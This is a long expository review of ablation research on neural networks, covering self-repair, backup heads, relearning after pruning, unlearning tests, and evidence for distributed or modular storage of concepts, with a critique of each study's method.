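Suppose a model reads "He drove in the nail with a" and gives "hammer" a score of 12.0 and "rock" a score of 11.0, which it will then convert to probabilities. Each score is roughly a sum of contributions, because the model adds its layers' outputs together. One group of neurons contributes 2.0 to "hammer" and nothing to "rock".

If the researcher removes these neurons and holds the output of every later layer at its normal value, "hammer" falls to 10.0 and "rock" wins. This loss of 2.0 is the neurons' direct effect. In an ordinary ablation, the later layers respond to the change. If they now add 1.4 more to "hammer" than before, its score falls only to 11.4 and it still wins. The loss of 0.6 is the total effect, and the difference between the two is the self-repair:

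self-repair = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

The total effect can also be larger than the direct one. Neurons in an early layer may have almost no direct effect on "hammer" but pass on information that later layers need, so removing them does a lot of harm.

### The Hydra effect

Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2 small and suspected that training dropout had caused it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

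Ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's preferred answer than it normally did. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers normally lowered the score of the preferred answer, but after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

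So self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still strengthen it. The only direct test is an informal experiment posted online, which used GPT-Neo, also trained without dropout. The input was ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. During the repeat, four attention heads in one layer attended to the token that had come next the first time. Removing one of these heads made the model's predictions worse, while removing the other three made them better. But once the first head was gone, removing the other three also made predictions worse, so they had started to help. The experimenter had the impression that models without dropout compensate less, but one model isn't enough to establish that. EleutherAI's versions of Pythia 160M with and without dropout would allow a fairer comparison.

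### Normalisation and erasure

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They identified two mechanisms that help compensate for the lost head, one of which is a side effect of how the final LayerNorm rescales activations.

Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and all the remaining contributions grow. If the correct token has a score of L and the head's direct effect on it is d, the score changes by

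(S/S′ − 1)·L − (S/S′)·d

With L = 12, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.24 − 0.51, or −0.27, so a 2% change in scale makes up for almost half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalisation typically offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The final normalisation multiplies every token's score by nearly the same factor, so it rarely changes which token ranks first. It can therefore distort a test based on raw scores or probabilities while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

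Zero ablation makes the distortion worse. Setting the output of one Pythia-160M head to zero reduced S on every token the researchers examined, while replacing it with the head's output on other text reduced S on 91% of tokens. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. The researchers recommend either freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation.

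The other mechanism is erasure, in which later neurons subtract part of what an earlier component added. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases studied. Which neurons compensated varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons for more than 16% of tokens.

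Self-repair was also incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some, the model barely compensated for a missing head, and on others it overcompensated and did better than before. A comparison of tools with animals should therefore examine the losses item by item, because a few overcompensated items can raise a category's average performance.

### Is the model reacting?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair follows any simple rule. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved the activity of these neurons gradually from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each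 of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the original neurons have their normal value, −1 when they have the value from the matching statement, and 0 halfway between. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of them, so these units contributed more to the correct verdict as the original signal weakened.

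Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only under severe ablation would have given a flat line followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the later units were already opposing the original neurons and that ablation only removes this opposition. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, and they chose units whose weights were already linked to words about truth, so the proportion with negative slopes may be much lower elsewhere.

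Their scale also shows how drastic zero ablation can be. The invented tool neuron from earlier has a value of 5 on texts that mention a tool and 3 on the rest. On a text about tools, a value of 4 corresponds to λ = 0 and the mean of 3.2 to λ = −0.8, but zero corresponds to λ = −4. Zeroing is therefore a strong case of spoofing, and units with negative slopes would counteract the change more strongly than if the signal were only missing.

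Layers often oppose each other even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2, so if the two outputs are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The correction grew and shrank with the earlier layer's output, as the release account requires. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, which Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link to the use of dropout in those models. But GPT-2 does repair itself, so corrections between adjacent layers can't fully explain self-repair.

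In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 small the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Li and Janson used, in which the model has to supply the right name. Three attention heads do most of the copying of that name. Removing them reduced the right name's margin over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads already supported the right name before the removal, so they did more than stop opposing it. A straight line with a negative slope can describe this case too, but here the model has another route to the answer.

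### Removing the backups as well

To find out whether a concept depends on either route, a researcher has to remove both. The difficulty is that a backup may look useless while the main neurons are working. Gong and colleagues get round this by measuring every candidate unit twice. They ablate the unit in the intact model, then ablate it again after removing the main set, and calculate

growth = effect with the main set removed − effect with the main set present

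The units with the largest growth are the most likely backups. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Freezing the normalisation factors raised the 94% to 98%. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate losses.

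Testing every feed-forward neuron this way would be slow, but a gradient-based estimate of the same growth did almost as well on the attention heads, at 94%. The practical approach is therefore to run attribution patching before and after removing a category's neurons, add to the set the neurons whose attribution grew most, and repeat. Pochinkov and Schoots similarly recalculated their scores after each round of removal.

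This search needs a control, because removing more neurons does more harm whether or not they are backups. The control compares removing the tool neurons and their supposed backups with removing the tool neurons and an equal number of neurons that another category uses. The evidence for the method is weaker outside the one circuit whose backups were already known. Across 12 further tests, growth had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

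### Repair in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran the same naming task on six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They removed attention heads with a similar combined direct effect in each model and recorded how far the margin for the right name fell. Then they repeated the ablation while holding the backup heads and the "copy-suppression" heads at their normal output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name the model is about to repeat.

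| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in margin | Fall with the other heads held at normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models did slightly better after the damage, while the three largest lost more than half of what the removed heads had contributed. One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release. Suppression normally lowered the margin by about 1.1 in that model, compared with 0.2 in the largest.

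The last column shows that the larger models were still compensating. The other heads' responses prevented a further loss of 1.29 in the 2.8B model, compared with 0.80 in the 410M model. The net recovery, however, declined with size. Gupta and colleagues tested one task and one training run at each size, so the sharp change between 1.4B and 2.8B may not appear elsewhere. Still, a concept that survives ablation in a small model could easily be lost in a larger one.

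To run the same check on a category, a researcher can record the later units' activity in the intact model, ablate the category's neurons, and test the ablated model twice, once with the later units free to respond and once with the suspected backups held at their recorded values. If accuracy falls only in the second test, the concept seemed to survive because of self-repair. Holding every later unit fixed would be a mistake for neurons in early layers, because it would also block their normal effect on the answer.

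### Retraining after pruning

Researchers can rule out recovery through training simply by testing the model right after ablation, before any fine-tuning. In some studies, they fine-tune the model on purpose to see whether a removed concept returns.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 for three epochs (passes through the data) to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. To find neurons for place names, they calculated each neuron's average activity on location tokens and on other tokens, and ranked the neurons by the absolute difference. They set the weights of the top-ranked half of all neurons to zero, then retrained each model on the labelling task.

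The table gives their F1 scores for the whole labelling task. F1 combines the share of labels that were right with the share of names the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

| | DistilBERT, location neurons | DistilGPT2, location neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Just after pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
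| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's recovery doesn't show that knowledge of place names survived the pruning. The model originally learned the task in only three epochs, so regaining most of its performance in two is not obviously faster than learning the task afresh. The retraining data also contained thousands of correctly labelled names. The pruning was not specific to locations either, since F1 fell by 95% on location names and by 96% on the task overall.

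In DistilGPT2, removing the supposed location neurons did much less harm than removing random ones, and the randomly pruned model regained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069). Lo and colleagues present the random pruning as confirmation that fast recovery is special to concept neurons, but a simpler explanation is that their ranking missed the neurons DistilGPT2 needed, so there was little damage to recover from.

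### Where the place names went

Lo and colleagues then ranked the neurons again to see where the concept had moved. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to locations fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4 (of six) rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

Part of this shift follows from the method, which ranks neurons. When pruning silences the top-ranked neurons, others move up even if they have not changed. Individual neurons give better evidence. One in layer 5 of DistilBERT had responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze" and "Administrative". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Malaysian" and "Bronze". It had started responding to place names while keeping some of its earlier role. Neurons that picked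 up the pruned concept had often responded to similar words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that this relationship is loose.

The figures for DistilGPT2 are unreliable. The last layer's share falls from 26% to 8% in the table for targeted pruning but rises from 7% to 28% in the table for random pruning. Both tables should start from much the same intact model, so one of them may have its columns reversed. If it is the table for targeted pruning, the concept moved into the last layer instead of out of it.

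### Ten rounds of removing deception

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) put DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, through ten cycles of removing features linked to deception and then retraining. "Deception" meant giving a false answer when the prompt asked for one. The features came from sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 features that were more active on 1,000 deceptive statements than on 1,000 truthful ones, then trained the model for five epochs on the deceptive statements alone.

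A score for deception dropped after every removal and recovered during every round of training. Kapelko takes this as evidence that the concept is redundant and distributed, but five epochs of training on deceptive statements would teach deception even to a model that had lost it completely or never had it. The score also compares the activity of features on the two sets of statements, so it is at best an indirect measure of whether the model gives false answers.

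General performance declined over the ten cycles, with perplexity on ordinary text rising from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko attributes this to deception being entangled with other abilities. But most of the rise came during the training phases, and repeated training on a narrow set of false statements could have caused it without any ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacked a control that removed random features. It also needed a control with the same training but no features removed.

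### Relearning speed as a test

Retraining can still provide evidence about what an ablation left behind, if the researcher measures how quickly the concept returns and compares this with a model that never knew it. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular data, has a standard form of this comparison. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes the Anamnesis Index, which is in essence

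AIN = (relearning time of the model that forgot) / (learning time of a model that never had the data)

Both measured times end when the model comes within a set margin of the original accuracy. A ratio of the two near 1 suggests that the removal worked, and a ratio well below 1 suggests that information remained.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on speech recognition models, without any ablation, in *Lost but not erased*. They trained models on one language, such as German, and then switched them abruptly to another, such as French. After 4,000 updates in French, a model's accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% it would get from scrambled audio. Yet models with early exposure to a language later learned it 14% faster than models with none.

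Any earlier training on speech can give a model a head start on a new language. A model first trained on German, with no earlier training in French, reached 80% accuracy in French with 30% fewer updates than an untrained model. Comparing relearning models only with untrained ones would therefore exaggerate how much of the lost language they had retained. The researchers added models first trained on a related language, and the relearning models still had an advantage over these. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model never trained on the lost language, so the surviving trace is in those layers.

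How well a concept recovers also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared two sets of text for retraining a model that appeared to have forgotten certain information. One set resembled the forgotten texts in sentence structure, and the other resembled the test questions. The first set restored the information almost completely after about 24 training steps and worked much better than the second. If the retraining sentences for tools resemble the original training text more closely than those for animals do, the tool concept will return faster even if the ablation removed both concepts equally well.

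In an ablation study, the comparison model also needs the same damage, because damage can slow all learning and hide the advantage of any knowledge that survived. Suppose a model without its tool neurons relearns tools in 80 steps, and an undamaged model that never knew about tools learns them in 60. The index is 80/60, or 1.33, which suggests that no knowledge of tools was left. But if the second model takes 100 steps after losing a matching set of neurons, the index is 0.8, and some knowledge of tools probably survived.

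A researcher can use invented facts, because nobody can retrain a large language model from scratch on text that never mentions tools. She could fine-tune one copy of a model on facts about imaginary tools and another on facts about imaginary animals, remove the same number of neurons from each, and then teach both copies the tool facts. She would need several pairs of copies, because an advantage as small as 14% could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

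She also has to make sure that the removed neurons stay removed. If she sets only a neuron's column wᵢ of W_out to zero, the neuron still has a value hᵢ, and the first training step can change the column and bring the neuron back. She can prevent this by also setting the neuron's row of W_in and its offset to zero, which makes hᵢ zero with ReLU or GeLU. The gradient for wᵢ is proportional to hᵢ, and the gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to wᵢ, so both gradients are zero and training leaves the neuron at zero. Any recovery then has to come from the rest of the network.

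## What survival shows about how a concept is stored

A concept can survive the loss of neurons because many neurons carry it, or because its answer scored far above the alternatives. So a model that still answers "hammer" with 30% of its neurons missing doesn't necessarily store the concept across many neurons, even if the test is sound and the model has had no chance to relearn anything. Caiado and Hahsler concluded from this kind of survival that reasoning is stored across many neurons, and Kapelko concluded the same about deception.

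### Spread and margin

Suppose k units each add 1/k to the score for "hammer", making 1 in total. The nearest rival, "rock", gets a score of t from units that the damage doesn't reach. An ablation removes each of the k units with probability p, and the model still answers "hammer" if the remaining signal exceeds t. Over many random masks, the remaining signal has

mean = 1 − p

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)/k)

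If dropout removes each unit with probability p = 0.3, the mean fraction of units kept is 0.7 however many units there are. The standard deviation of that fraction is 0.46 for one unit and 0.046 for a hundred. The table shows how often the answer survives.

| Units carrying "hammer" | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.8, with dropout's rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 85% | 15% | 85% |
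| 100 | Almost 100% | About 1% | More than 99% |

Spreading a concept's signal across many units protects it against a weak rival but makes it more likely to lose to a strong one. With a hundred units, the total left after masking is almost always near 0.7, which is below the strong rival's 0.8. A single unit keeps its full value of 1 whenever it isn't masked, so a concept stored there survives 70% of the time, compared with 1% for the spread signal. A higher survival rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is more widely spread.

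Inference-time dropout at a rate of 0.3 divides the surviving units' activations by 0.7, which restores the average total to its original level. A concept can therefore survive this dropout but fail when a researcher permanently removes a random 30% of neurons without rescaling the rest.

Bullinaria found the same dependence on margin in small trained networks. He taught a network with 100 hidden units a mixture of regular and irregular items, some of them 20 times as frequent as others. Frequent and regular items finished training furthest from the threshold for a correct response. When he removed connections at random, the items nearest the threshold failed first. All the items used the same hidden units, so the order of failure reflected their margins rather than where the network stored them.

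The units in the threshold model contribute equally and simply add up, whereas the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. The threshold model has no self-repair, and its missing units never pass on misleading values. It also assumes that ablation leaves the score for the rival, "rock", unchanged. If ablation cut that score by 30% too, from 0.8 to 0.56, "hammer" would usually stay ahead at 0.7. The percentages show that survival is a poor guide to how widely a concept is spread across units, even in a very simple case, but these simplifications mean they are not predictions for a real model.

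### Which items fail under which masks

The variation between masks is a better guide. If unit i contributes cᵢ, and the contributions add up to 1, the variance of the remaining signal is p(1 − p)Σcᵢ². This gives an effective number of units:

1/Σcᵢ² = p(1 − p) / variance

If the signal has a standard deviation of 0.15 across masks at p = 0.3, the effective number is 0.21/0.0225, or about nine. If one unit carries half the signal and fifty others carry 1% each, the effective number is only 3.9, although 51 units take part. To use the formula, a researcher has to record the score gap between "hammer" and "rock" under each mask, because right-or-wrong answers hide most of the variation. She also has to scale the gap so that it is 0 with all the units removed and 1 with all of them present.

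The effective number can fall below 1 when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Bullinaria found many such cases in a network with 30 hidden units, where single contributions were often larger than the total, so removing one could shift the answer in either direction. Such cases were rare in a network with 100 hidden units. He warns that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of units before lesion results become reliable.

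The shape of the dose curve also helps show how a concept is stored, at least for a single item. The steepness of the fall in survival reflects how widely the concept is spread across units, and the dose at which the fall occurs reflects the margin. With one unit, survival falls in a straight line, from 90% at a dose of 10% to 70% at 30%. With a hundred units and a threshold of 0.8, it falls from almost 100% to 1% over the same range. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 moves the steep fall to doses between 40% and 60%.

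Averaging over a category can erase this difference completely. Suppose the items' thresholds are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that a remaining signal S exceeds a randomly chosen threshold is S, and the average of S is 1 − p. The category's average accuracy therefore falls linearly as p increases, whether one unit or a hundred carry the signal.

The individual results still differ. At a dose of 30%, all three of these arrangements give 70% accuracy on average:

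- If all the items depend on one shared unit, they all fail under three masks in ten and all survive under the rest.
- If each item has its own unit, a different 30% or so of the items fail under each mask.
- If a hundred shared units carry the signal, much the same 30% of items fail under every mask, because those items have the strongest rivals.

A grid of items against masks shows which pattern is present, and it needs no data beyond what a careful study already collects.

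### Other reasons a concept survives

Even a clear sign that many units carry a signal doesn't rule out several other explanations for survival.

| Why the concept may survive | How to check |
|---|---|
| A few neurons hold spare copies | Remove the likely backups as well |
| The answer is frequent or has weak rivals | Match items for frequency and for the intact model's lead over the nearest rival |
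| The prompt contains cues | Remove the question and see whether the answer stays the same |
| Undamaged attention layers or word embeddings carry the concept | Damage those parts too |
| A simpler skill is enough to pass the test | Reword the items so that the simpler skill gives a wrong answer |

Spare copies of a concept are easy to mistake for a distributed representation because both can survive random removal. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "hammer", removing each with a probability of 0.3 leaves at least one 91% of the time. At the same removal rate, a concept shared across ten units survives 85% of the time if more than half of them must remain. But a researcher who found the two "hammer" neurons could remove the concept completely.

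A distributed representation in Hinton and colleagues' sense also requires each unit to help represent other things, and random damage doesn't test that.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) shows that the effect of ablation can depend heavily on which neurons are removed. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. The researchers ranked the neurons in these blocks by importance for various domains, in six models. When they zeroed the top 10% for code in every layer, scores on two programming benchmarks fell to 0.4% or less. When they zeroed the same number of unimportant neurons, the scores stayed within five points of the original. Removing only the second set would have made code look robust. The comparison doesn't establish that the first set serves only code, because low-ranked neurons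 are a weak control.

### Random subsets of a layer

Some networks do spread information so widely that almost any large enough sample of neurons contains it. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy. They define it as

DR = 1 − f/n

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that keeps a set share of the full layer's accuracy, such as 90%. In ResNet50, an image network, they found that a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Different random subsets of the same size gave very similar results, which is the pattern expected from many units with small contributions.

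Nanda and colleagues also compared random neurons with principal components, the directions along which the layer's activity varies most. Once a random set included more than about 20% of the layer's neurons, it did about as well as the same number of principal components. But a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer needed more than 90% of them to come close to its full accuracy. A concept may therefore survive heavy damage because the layer has far more neurons than the task needs, and the same concept could be fragile in a narrower layer.

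The classes did not suffer equally. These are accuracies for five of the ten:

| | All 2,048 neurons | Random 20% | Random 5% | One neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 93% | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| Automobile | 94% | 91% | 79% | 0% |
| Dog | 86% | 80% | 68% | 6% |
| Deer | 86% | 77% | 57% | 1% |
| Cat | 80% | 69% | 50% | 17% |

Cats had the lowest intact accuracy and lost the most at 5%, as they would if their margins were small. But intact accuracy can't fully explain the losses, because dogs and deer started level and deer fell 11 points further. The 60% accuracy for trucks in the last column, with one neuron left, is weak evidence of survival. Average accuracy over all ten classes was about 12%, barely above chance, so the classifier was probably calling a large share of the pictures trucks.

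Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset, so they measured what information the neurons held, not whether the original network could have used it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this difference with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

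These results also come from image networks, not language models. Nanda and colleagues mention earlier work that found small, sufficient subsets of neurons in two language models, but those neurons were selected instead of drawn at random. The finding shows that the models had more neurons than the tasks needed, but it doesn't show that any random sample would have been enough.

### Living things and objects in one shared network

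A model that loses animals before tools does not necessarily store them in different places. Research on patients suggests that the difference may depend on the kind of damage. Herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that destroys brain tissue, often leaves people worse at naming living things than objects. Semantic dementia rarely does, although both diseases centre on the same region at the front of the temporal lobes.

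*Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* (Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers, 2007) compared seven patients with each disease. The two groups matched words to pictures about equally well, averaging 90% and 86%. The naming tests used animals and objects of similar familiarity.

| Naming test | Encephalitis, animals | Encephalitis, objects | Dementia, animals | Dementia, objects |
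|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names, 16 pairs | 72% | 93% | 48% | 44% |
| Ordinary names, 30 pairs | 61% | 83% | 45% | 40% |
| Specific names, such as "kingfisher" | 28% | 34% | 26% | 27% |

Only four of the dementia patients took the longer test, but the shorter one shows the same contrast between the groups.

They then reproduced both patterns in one small network. It had a layer for what things look like, a layer for names and descriptions, and a shared "semantic" layer that connected the two. Every semantic unit helped represent every concept. The network learned 30 living things and 30 man-made objects, each in six groups such as birds or cars. As in real life, the groups of living things shared many properties, while the groups of objects shared few.

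When Lambon Ralph and colleagues removed random connections to, from and within the semantic layer, the network became equally bad at naming living and nonliving things. When they added random noise to the same connections instead, it became worse at naming living things than nonliving things. They compared the two types of damage at levels that gave similar scores for matching words to pictures, so one wasn't simply more severe than the other.

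These results arise because the network could fail in two ways, by giving no name or by giving the wrong one. It named a picture only if a name's activity exceeded 0.5. Missing connections weakened the signals, so an object often activated no name. A weakened signal for an animal could still drift towards the region that all animals shared, but the network might then settle on the wrong animal. Naming therefore declined about equally for objects and living things. Noise left the signals strong but pushed them in random directions, so the network confused things with similar representations. Living things had more close neighbours, which means stronger rivals in the threshold model.

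Lambon Ralph and colleagues chose noise because they expected it to hurt living things more, so that result alone is weak support. Three further predictions are better evidence, because they tested them on patients:

- Encephalitis patients should name more pictures than dementia patients who understand words equally well.
- They should more often give a neighbour's name, such as "dog" for a fox, while dementia patients should more often say "animal" or nothing.
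- Their difficulty with living things should shrink when they have to give specific names, because makes of car resemble one another as closely as kinds of bird do.

All three held. On the last, the gap between animals and objects was 6 points, compared with 22 on the longer test of ordinary names. With only seven patients and 14 items of each kind, the test could have missed a moderate gap. But one patient named half of the animals and half of the objects, so the gap was not small merely because everyone scored near zero.

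Yang and colleagues damaged LLaVA with noise, while *Artificial Aphasias* set weights to zero, and the two methods could give different results on whether animals or tools are more fragile. Anyone who finds a difference between the two categories should repeat the test with the other kind of damage and with specific names. If the model no longer does worse on animals when it has to tell a kingfisher from a heron and a Rolls-Royce from a Bentley, it probably confuses similar things rather than having trouble with animals as such.

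This account covers only part of the clinical evidence. Lambon Ralph and colleagues did not set out to explain patients with the reverse pattern, who lose knowledge of objects but keep knowledge of animals. Together, the two kinds of patient form a double dissociation, which some researchers take as evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are stored separately.

### What a double dissociation can establish

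The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), he was responding to a problem raised by Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex, wherever it occurred, disturbed the rat's memory of a complex maze, but memory of a simpler maze survived the loss of up to half the cortex. The two memories could depend on the same tissue and differ only in how much of it they needed, like two answers with thresholds of 0.85 and 0.5.

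Teuber proposed looking for a second patient, with damage in a different place and the opposite pattern. If one task were more vulnerable to damage in general, both patients should do worse on it. He wrote that such a pair was needed for "conclusive proof" that a function belonged to a particular area.

Later work has shown that a double dissociation isn't conclusive. Two lesions that differ only in size can produce opposite patterns, as in Bullinaria's crossing curves. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that chance can produce them too.

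Davies accepts all this but denies that it undermines the method. He argues that neuropsychologists never had a logical rule for deducing separate modules from a double dissociation. They infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and network models have given them more explanations to compare. Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on the 1995 study, is more sceptical. He concludes that double dissociation can't be a general principle for discovering how the mind is organised, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. He thinks even a one-way dissociation can be informative. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not made-up ones, which is hard to explain with certain network models of reading.

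In practice the two positions are close. A double dissociation between animals and tools supports the claim that separate neurons store them to the extent that the researcher has excluded other explanations. She can exclude far more of these in a language model than a clinician can in patients, because she can apply both lesions to identical copies of one model, vary the size of the lesions, repeat each one with hundreds of masks and match the test items beforehand.

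Davies identifies two assumptions in the study of patients that apply differently to language models. The first is that all healthy people share the same mental organisation, which lets researchers compare two patients. A single study of identical copies of a model doesn't need this assumption, but generalising to another model does. Such generalisations can fail, as when Hinton and Shallice's advantage for food words vanished in a second network. The second assumption is that damage removes components without adding any. Zero ablation can violate it by adding false information, an effect called spoofing.

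### The case for modules

Han and colleagues found that language and three kinds of reasoning depend on largely different neurons, and they argue that this should be expected because separate neurons would protect against interference. A model often has to handle grammar, motives and physical events in the same passage, and mixed signals could corrupt one another. Training could cause a similar problem, since a change to the weights that improves arithmetic might damage the information the model stores about people. Biologists sometimes explain specialised brain areas by the energy they save, since the brain then needs to activate only a few neurons for each task, but this explanation doesn't apply to language models because their training doesn't penalise active neurons.

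This is a plausible reason to keep computations apart, but doing so doesn't require separate *neurons*. Two signals can share every neuron without interfering if their directions are at right angles and the next layer reads each direction separately. The argument for separate neurons is stronger inside the feed-forward layer, where the function σ can mix signals that share a neuron.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for this other kind of separation. They looked for it in separate groups of neurons, in directions at right angles to one another, and in directions at any angle. They then removed one part of the activity at a time and checked for a double dissociation.

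Their clearest result comes from small recurrent networks that learned 11 simple tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, removing the neurons most active in each task scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, and searching for a better grouping of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. Removing directions in activation space scored 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles to each other and 0.47 when they could be at any angle. This suggests that the tasks were separable by direction, even though they didn't divide along individual neurons.

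The evidence for language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues looked for separate sets of directions for grammar and meaning, and they write in their abstract that ablation separates the two. But their test on language models only measures whether sentences with the same grammar are close together along the "grammar" directions and whether paraphrases are close together along the "meaning" directions. It doesn't measure damage to behaviour. Rotated directions separated grammar from meaning much better than groups of neurons did. Because a more flexible search can find a separation more easily, they tested on new sentences and ran control experiments. These results don't show whether removing the grammar directions would spare a model's grasp of meaning.

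Separate and shared storage can also coexist. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier of aphasia types to guide damage to language models. It reports that this method isolated circuits for particular language functions, but that the profiles of different aphasia types were heavily entangled.

### Removing a direction instead of neurons

If two abilities share every neuron, removing random neurons will hurt both, and their similar losses may look like evidence against modules. A researcher who suspects this can remove a direction and leave all the neurons in place. Millière and Buckner describe a method for doing so, called iterative nullspace projection. She first trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, such as whether a text mentions a tool, from a layer's activity h. If w is the direction the classifier uses, scaled to length 1, she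 replaces h with

h′ = h − (w · h)w

This removes everything along w. She then trains a new classifier on h′, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear classifier can detect the concept. Finally, she runs the model with the altered activity and repeats the test.

Random ablation leaves part of a concept's signal, so whether the concept survives depends on the margin. Erasing the concept's linear signal from a layer removes all of that signal, however many neurons carried it. Ravfogel and colleagues applied a version of this method to BERT, which needs information about whether a word is inside a relative clause (such as "that the boys like") to match a verb to the right subject. They pushed the activity towards "inside" or "outside" and measured changes in the verb errors, which tests whether the model uses the information and not just whether it is present.

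A classifier for tools may rely partly on related information, such as whether a text is about building work, so removing its direction removes that information too. As a control, removing the same number of directions for an unrelated concept would show how much harm comes from the removal itself. If the model still recognises tools after the tool directions are removed, it may be using another layer, another token position or a nonlinear signal that the classifiers missed.
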